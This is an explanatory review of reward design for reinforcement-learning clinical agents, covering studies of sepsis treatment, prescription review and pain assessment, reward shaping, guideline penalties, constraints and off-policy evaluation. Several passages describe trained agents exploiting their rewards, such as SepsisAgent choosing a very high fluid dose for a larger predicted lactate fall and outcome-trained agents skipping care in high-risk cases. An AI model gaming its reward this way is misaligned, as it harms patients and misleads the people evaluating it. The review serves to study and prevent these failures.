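Doctors often have to decide what to find out before they decide what to do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built three simulated tasks of this kind: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting a blood thinner. The agent asks about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. Each question deducts 0.03 points, and the value of the final action depends on the patient's hidden condition. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly.

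They trained some agents on the outcome and the question costs alone. Others also earned credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. This is a reward for gathering information rather than for following a guideline, but it raises the same problem of weight. The training reward was

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})$$

where $U$ is the value of the final action, $n$ the number of questions, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The credits for individual questions add up to the difference between the first and last entropy, as in potential-based shaping. The final potential is not zero, however, so the agent earns more for ending with less uncertainty, even if the extra information could not change the decision. The sum does have a limit. With three possible severity levels and $\lambda = 0.2$, it cannot exceed 0.22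 points, the cost of about seven questions.

In the pain task, the credit helped. Murphy and Saenz tested all the agents on 60 new cases, leaving the credit out of the scores. Over three training runs, agents trained with the credit scored 0.313 on average and those trained without it scored 0.285, though the ranges overlap. The gain was clearer in the 35 cases of moderate severity, where the share with at least one of 12 attempts scoring close to the best strategy rose from 38% to 67%. But the agents asked only 2.1 questions on average, compared with almost four under the best strategy.

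Outcome-only training raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the score in high-risk cases from 0.160 to 0.098. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best strategy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The outcome-only agent most often asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and earned 0.17. This example shows how the agent can fail, but the test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to estimate how often it does.

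The right weight for the credit varies between tasks. In the blood thinner task, a useful question reduces the entropy by about 0.33, so its credit outweighs the penalty for asking only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.09. The agent asked an average of 1.2 questions with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2. The best strategy is to ask about three. But the average score fell as the weight rose, from −0.010 to −0.036 and then −0.091, because asking about the right number of questions did not improve the agent's decisions enough to make up for the penalty.

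Training reduced high-risk performance most clearly in the prescription task. The agent first learned to imitate a careful protocol, which gave it a score of 0.195 in high-risk cases. After outcome-only GRPO, its overall score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its high-risk score fell to 0.032. With the information credit, the high-risk score was still only 0.043. Seven of the 60 cases were high-risk, so the loss of 0.163 in those cases lowered the overall average by only about 0.02, while asking 1.5 fewer questions per case added 0.045. The outcome reward itself favoured the less careful agent because it was averaged over all patients. These figures come from a single training run for each reward.

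Murphy and Saenz recommend two tests before starting reinforcement learning. The first compares the best strategy with the best fixed action taken without asking questions. The gap was 0.161 in the pain task but only 0.075 in the blood thinner task, so asking questions could add little there. The second checks whether the untrained agent ever comes close to the best strategy in 12 attempts at a case, since GRPO cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

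Passing both tests is only weak evidence that training will go well, though failing either is a good reason not to start. The pain task passed both, yet outcome-only training still lowered the high-risk score. An action that the agent takes in 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of appearing at least once in 12 attempts, but about two-thirds of training groups of eight attempts would not contain it. In a further experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed most of the high-risk examples from the imitation data. The agent could still find a near-best course for every high-risk case within 12 attempts. After GRPO with the information credit, it could do so for only 14% of those cases, although its average score on them improved.

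### Ten points for breaking a guideline

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* describes SepsisAgent, an agent that recommends fluids and vasopressors. Before choosing a dose, the agent can test several options in a *world model*, a neural network trained on about 14,000 intensive-care stays to predict how a patient will respond. The agent first learned from examples and then trained with GRPO on simulated stays.

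The designers start with Raghu and colleagues' rewards, which include +15 for survival and −15 for death, and add the "fixed penalty" of 10 for breaking a sepsis guideline. They multiply the total by 0.1 and clip it to the range from −2 to 2. The paper does not specify whether the penalty applies once per stay or to each violation, which makes a large difference. The table leaves out the SOFA and lactate rewards.

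| Simulated stay | Penalty once per stay | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, no violations | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Survival, one violation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Survival, three violations | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Survival, four violations | 0.5 | −2 (clipped) |
| Death, no violations | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Death, one or more violations | −2 (clipped) | −2 (clipped) |

Survival always scores higher than death if the penalty applies only once. If it applies to each violation, a patient who survives after three violations scores the same as one who dies after none. With four violations, the total is −2 whether the patient lives or dies, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the patient alive.

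The untrained model followed the guideline in 78% of its decisions, which would mean about 2.6 violations in an average stay of about 12 steps. Imitating examples raised adherence to 96.9%, or about 0.4 violations per stay, before GRPO began. GRPO added only one more percentage point, so most of the gain came from imitation rather than from the guideline reward, as with GUIDER.

According to the paper, tanh keeps the intermediate rewards from dominating the outcome, but as the lactate loop showed, limiting each step does not limit the sum. Eight large falls in lactate, at almost 2 points each, could together earn more than the reward for survival. Few patients would have that many, so the usual sums are much smaller. Clipping limits the total but also erases differences between outcomes. When every attempt in a GRPO group ends in survival, neither tanh nor clipping helps, because the lactate,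 SOFA and guideline terms determine the whole update, however small they are.

### New attempts in a learned simulator

An agent that tries treatments in a simulator can correct its overestimates of untried treatments, which a program limited to old records cannot do, but the correction is only as accurate as the simulator. Murphy and Saenz wrote the rules of their tasks themselves, so their agents could exploit the reward but not errors in the patient model. SepsisAgent's world model learned from hospital records, so it can reproduce the same severity bias as a policy trained directly on them.

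The predictions can be rough. In one example from the paper, a 76-year-old man has a blood pressure of 70 mm Hg and a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L, and is not in shock. The world model predicts that a low dose of fluid will bring his lactate to 2.3 and a very high dose will bring it to 1.3. SepsisAgent chooses the very high dose. The larger predicted fall in lactate would earn 1.1 points more than the smaller one, as much as a four-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival would earn. The simulated patient's next results include a negative liver enzyme level, which is impossible.

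Language models that had access to the world model but were not trained to use it often pursued a quick rise in blood pressure. Three such models gave dangerously high doses in 7% to 10% of a sample of 241 stays, compared with 0.8% for SepsisAgent. Training evidently reduced this failure, although the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Reward scale also matters less with GRPO than in offline training, where larger rewards weaken the effect of CQL's conservative penalty. GRPO normalises the rewards, so making them all larger does not weaken the penalty it usually includes for moving too far from the starting model.

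Off-policy evaluation remains just as difficult, because SepsisAgent still had to be judged on recorded stays. Weighted importance sampling gave it a score of 11.14, against 5.27 for the doctors. In the full dataset, 33% of patients died within 90 days, so a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death would average about 5.1, close to the doctors' score. If the agent's score also mainly reflects survival, it implies a mortality of about 13%. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors are very unlikely to prevent more than half of all deaths, so the estimate is probably far too optimistic.

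## Ways to keep the outcome first

Off-policy evaluation may not reveal a bad reward after training, so it is safer to limit the guideline reward's influence beforehand. A designer can keep that reward small, or take the guideline out of the reward and use it another way. These methods protect against different problems, and only some protect survival.

### Setting the weight from a tolerated loss

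The earlier limit on lost survival also works in reverse. The designer chooses $e$, the largest acceptable fall in survival, and keeps the weight at or below

$$w = \frac{2Re}{\Delta}$$

This needs no patient data, only the outcome reward $R$ and the shaping range $\Delta$. Take $R = 15$ and a bonus of 2 for each of 18 steps in the target range, so that $\Delta = 36$. For a tolerated loss of one percentage point,

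$$w = \frac{2 \times 15 \times 0.01}{36} \approx 0.008$$

This is the earlier limit of 0.3 points for a whole stay in range, or less than 0.017 per step.

The guarantee holds no matter how badly the guideline conflicts with survival, as long as the program finds the best policy for the total reward and rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor below 1, the rule limits the loss of discounted outcome return, which can differ from survival when stays vary in length.

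Shaping this weak may no longer help. In the earlier example with 100 patients on each treatment, the program had a 25% chance of choosing the worse one. If the guideline favours the better treatment by six steps, the permitted bonus lowers that chance only to about 23%. A tolerance of five percentage points would lower it to about 17%, but the guarantee would then allow five more deaths per hundred patients. DeepEN did best with a median shaping return of a fifth of the outcome reward, whereas the rule limits the entire range to a fiftieth when the tolerance is one point.

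A designer can justify a larger weight by showing that treatment affects only part of the range. If no choice of treatment changes the time in range by more than six steps on average, the relevant range is 12 and the weight can rise to 0.025. The six-step limit has to come from records or medical knowledge, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy.

### Capping the whole stay

Instead of shrinking every bonus, the designer can cap their sum. The program keeps a running total $B_t$ of the bonuses earned so far, and its reward at each step is the change in the capped total:

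$$F_t = \min(B_{t+1}, c) - \min(B_t, c)$$

With $R = 15$ and a tolerance of one percentage point, the cap $c$ is 0.3. The bonus can then be 0.05 per step, three times what the weight rule allows, because it stops accruing after six steps in range. If the reward also includes penalties, the shaping total needs a lower limit too, and the distance between the two limits is the shaping range. The cap should apply before the outcome reward is added. SepsisAgent clipped the sum of the shaping and outcome rewards, which can erase the difference between survival and death.

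The running total has to be part of the state. Suppose two patients have identical measurements, but one has already earned 0.3 points and the other 0.1. Another step in range earns the first patient nothing and the second 0.05. A program that sees only the measurements will learn an average that is wrong for both and depends on how doctors treated such patients earlier in their stays.

Adding the bonus total to the state leaves fewer records per state when data are already scarce. With six equal bonuses, the total has seven possible values, so the AI Clinician's 750 states would become 5,250, each with a seventh as many records on average. The cap also ends the bonuses' guidance early. A patient who spends the first day in range earns all six bonuses, and after that only the outcome reward guides treatment.

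### Bonuses that run out during training

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, prove a different result about bounded shaping. Their potential depends on everything the program has experienced since training began. For example, it could be the number of different actions the program has tried. If this potential can only rise and has an upper limit, then for any chosen amount $\varepsilon$ there is a point in training after which the remaining rises add up to less than $\varepsilon$. From then on, the shaping cannot favour one policy over another by more than $\varepsilon$, so the best policy for the total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the original reward.

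One experiment compared three kinds of reward shaping on the task of getting an underpowered car out of a valley. A plain bonus for distance from the valley floor made the car climb higher early in training, but the program eventually learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the bonuses. Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same distance prevented this but did not speed up learning. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training did speed up learning, and the program still reached the goal.

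The theorem excludes a blood pressure bonus limited to 2 points per step, even though the bonus is bounded at each step, because it is worth as much at the end of training as at the start. It also excludes a patient's health score, because the score can fall. The theorem does not show how long the shaping takes to fade. It is also of little use for a program that learns from old records, because rewards for new experience work by changing what the program tries next.

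### Using short-term rewards only to discard treatments

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, keep short-term rewards out of the final training altogether. Their method for sepsis has four steps:

1. Learn a separate value of each treatment for each reward. One reward is ±100 for 90-day survival or death, and four others measure changes in SOFA and lactate over one and two time steps.
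2. Draw many random sets of weights for these rewards. For each set, pick a treatment at random, with better odds for those with a higher weighted value.
3. Discard every treatment that no draw picked.
4. Train a new program on survival alone, with a choice of only the remaining treatments.

They first tried this in a simple sepsis simulator with three treatments that are either on or off. To mimic scarce outcomes, they hid the final reward in 90% of the training episodes. When they added the short-term rewards directly to the outcome reward, raising the short-term rewards' weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average return from 2 to −8, worse than training on the outcome alone. Pruning gave stable results across the weights they tried.

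They then applied the method to 20,912 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The table shows three levels of pruning, with standard errors for the survival score.

| Pruning | Treatments left, out of 25 | Doctors' choices still available | Survival score (WIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

The doctors scored 51.9, while the best version of BCQ scored 51 and the best version of CQL scored 35. Without discounting, a score of 66 means 83% of patients survive, compared with 76% under the doctors. But a standard error of 19 equals 9.5 percentage points of survival, so the seven-point gain could easily be noise. The highest score also came from the version that ruled out half of what the doctors did.

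The final choice among the remaining treatments depends only on survival, but pruning may already have removed the best one. In the simulators, Shirali and colleagues drew the weights so that each short-term reward counted, on average, ten times as much as the outcome. If they did the same with the hospital records and did not rescale the rewards, a lasting one-point fall in SOFA would count as much as 30 points of outcome reward, or 15 percentage points of survival, because the fall appears once in the one-step changes and twice in the two-step changes. Pruning could therefore remove a treatment that saves lives without quickly improving SOFA or lactate. Mild pruning reduces this risk but leaves more treatments to compare using the same few outcomes.

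### Guidelines as constraints

A guideline can also restrict the policy directly. If a rule concerns the treatment itself, the designer can use an *action mask* to remove forbidden treatments from the available actions, as den Hengst did with ventilator settings. If a rule concerns the patient's condition, the designer can limit the average number of violations per stay. Let $C(\pi)$ be this average and $d$ the limit. The program then has to maximise $O(\pi)$ while keeping $C(\pi) \le d$.

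The usual method is to maximise the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = O(\pi) - \lambda\,[C(\pi) - d]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero or above. The algorithm raises it when the policy has more violations than permitted and lowers it, though never below zero, when the policy has fewer. While $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the program is maximising $O(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)$, which is an ordinary outcome reward with a guideline penalty of weight $\lambda$. The designer chooses how many violations to permit, and the algorithm finds the corresponding weight.

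The earlier treatments A and B show how such a limit can lower survival. Suppose A saves 80% of patients and leaves blood pressure out of range for eight steps per stay, while B saves 76% and leaves it out of range for two. If the designer permits five steps on average, the program does best by giving each treatment to half of the patients. Survival is then 78%, two percentage points lower than with A alone, although the designer never chose to give up those points. The multiplier settles at 0.2, the same as the bonus at which A and B tied before.

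A constraint of this kind puts the guideline first. To put the outcome first, the designer can instead minimise guideline violations among policies whose survival is within $e$ of the best. If $e$ is one percentage point, the program could give B to at most a quarter of the patients, and at that limit survival would be 79%, with 6.5 steps out of range. This condition is hard to check. With 100 patients on each treatment, the standard error of the difference in survival is about six percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 3,400 patients on each.

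Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combine a Lagrangian with a filter. They trained a version of IQL in the ICU-Sepsis simulator with four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline. The trained policy still had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared. A filter that checks each treatment before the patient receives it then reduced the rate to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions.

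Zhang and Mi describe the trained policy's 78.4% survival rate as competitive. In the same simulator, however, Choudhary and colleagues found 78% survival with random treatment and 88% with the best policy. The constrained policy therefore improved survival little, if at all, compared with random treatment, and its compliance does not make up for that.

### Patients the guideline does not fit

The constraints also apply to patients for whom the guideline is wrong. Someone with severe heart failure may not tolerate 30 mL of fluid per kilogram. A rule requiring a MAP of at least 65 would forbid a pressure of 62 in the 78-year-old, even though 62 is within the range suggested for that age.

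A penalty allows some exceptions. With $R = 15$ and a penalty of 0.2 per violation, the program will break the rule once if doing so raises the chance of survival by more than 0.7 percentage points. A mask never allows a violation, whatever the benefit. If a mask lowers survival by ten percentage points in the 5% of patients who need an exception, overall survival falls by only half a percentage point, which off-policy evaluation is very unlikely to detect.

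Masks are best kept for treatments that are dangerous for nearly everyone, or for strong recommendations with known exceptions written into the rule. The program also needs a fallback for when rules conflict and leave no permitted treatment, such as when one requires more fluid and another forbids it. If a mask changes a fifth of all decisions, the designers should estimate survival separately for the affected patients and have clinicians review a sample of their cases. Someone also has to update the rules when the guideline changes.

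### Lowering or learning the weight

A designer who wants strong guidance only early on can lower the shaping weight to zero during training. If the program then trains on the outcome alone for long enough to correct its estimates, the final policy no longer depends on the bonuses. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a value in a table still contains about 10% of its old error after 22 updates, even if all later values are already right, and a rarely used treatment may get few updates. Programs that reuse stored rewards also have to recalculate them at the new weight.

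Potential-based rewards do not need to fade, but a designer may still want to change them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that dynamic potentials cancel only if each step adds the new potential of the next state and subtracts the old potential of the current state. If the weight changes from $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}$ during a step, the reward has to be $\gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$. Using the same weight for both terms leaves a remainder whenever the weight changes.

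A fading bonus helps little when a program learns from fixed records. Once the bonus's weight reaches zero, a program that stores its values in a table will converge to the same policy as if it had trained on survival from the start. A neural network may keep something useful or harmful from the earlier phase, and no theorem lets us predict which.

In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) use a two-level algorithm to learn the weights on the shaping reward. One level trains the policy on the combined reward, and the other adjusts the weights to improve the resulting policy's performance on the original reward alone. The weights can differ between states and actions.

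They tested this on a pole-balancing task, with a bonus for pushes that reduced the tilt. When they reversed the bonus so that it punished good pushes, adding it to the reward kept performance low throughout. In one version of the task, two of their three algorithms learned negative weights for the bonus and kept the pole up for about 180 of a possible 200 steps. A single learned weight worked better than state-dependent weights when the bonus was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, but worse when it was helpful on one side and harmful on the other. A blood pressure target that suits younger patients but harms older ones would be a similar mixture.

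*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) criticises Hu and colleagues' method for needing a useful shaping reward. Their test with a reversed bonus only weakly answers this criticism, because a consistently wrong signal becomes useful when its sign is flipped. But their method also outperformed the alternatives they tested when the shaping rewards were random, so it can at least reduce the damage from a useless signal.

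According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, no theorem guarantees that the method preserves the best policy. Its goal can also be ambiguous. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for avoiding this: for each weight, either only one policy is best for the combined reward, or all the best policies score equally on the original reward. Treatments A and B violate this condition at a bonus of 0.2, where their total rewards tie but their survival rates differ by four percentage points.

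The larger obstacle in medicine is that the upper level depends on measuring how each new policy affects the outcome. Hu and colleagues measured this by running the policy, with 1.2 million training steps per test, as many as in 86,000 sepsis stays of 14 steps each. A hospital program would have to use off-policy estimates and could choose a weight because its estimate happened to be too high. If 20 weights were equally good and their survival estimates had independent standard errors of five percentage points, the highest estimate would be about nine points too high. Estimates from the same patients share much of their error, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The designers should at least choose the weight on one set of patients and estimate survival on another.

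### Limiting rewards to what the records support

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, use the records to narrow the choice of weights before anyone settles on a policy. They call a set of weights admissible if the policy it produces passes two tests:

- It is *consistent* with past practice: under those weights, its estimated value is close to that of the clinicians' policy, neither far above nor far below.
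- It is *evaluable*: the lower confidence limit of its value is not too far below the estimate itself.

The designer proposes weights, and an algorithm searches for the nearest admissible ones. Prasad and colleagues applied this to taking patients off mechanical ventilation, using 6,883 admissions. Their reward combined penalties for ventilation beyond 48 hours, reinsertion of the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. Starting from a penalty on long ventilation alone, the search moved to weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. The effective sample size rose from 2.0 to 13.3, still very small for a test set of 3,883 admissions. With equal starting weights, it rose from 79.9 to 95.6.

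The method makes a policy easier to evaluate, but it does not put the outcome first. All the patients in the data had left hospital alive, so the reward had no term for death. Requiring consistency also preserves the clinicians' habits. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians tend to keep patients on the ventilator longer than necessary, and the admissible weights favoured similarly cautious policies. One search, which began with only the penalty for abnormal vital signs, ended with a weight of −0.06 on the penalty for putting the tube back in, which turns that penalty into a small reward. Someone with medical knowledge therefore still has to check weights that pass both tests.

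### What to report

Readers can check most of these problems for themselves if a study reports the following:

- The complete reward formula, with the sign of every term, the treatment of missing measurements and the rule for the last step.
- The shaping range, both as the formula allows it and as it occurs in the records, converted into percentage points of survival.
- The discount factor together with the length of a time step.
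- The typical and maximum episode length, separately for survivors and patients who died, and what ends an episode.
- Results at several shaping weights, including zero, with everything else unchanged.
- Estimated survival for every policy, scored without the shaping reward, with its uncertainty and the effective sample size.
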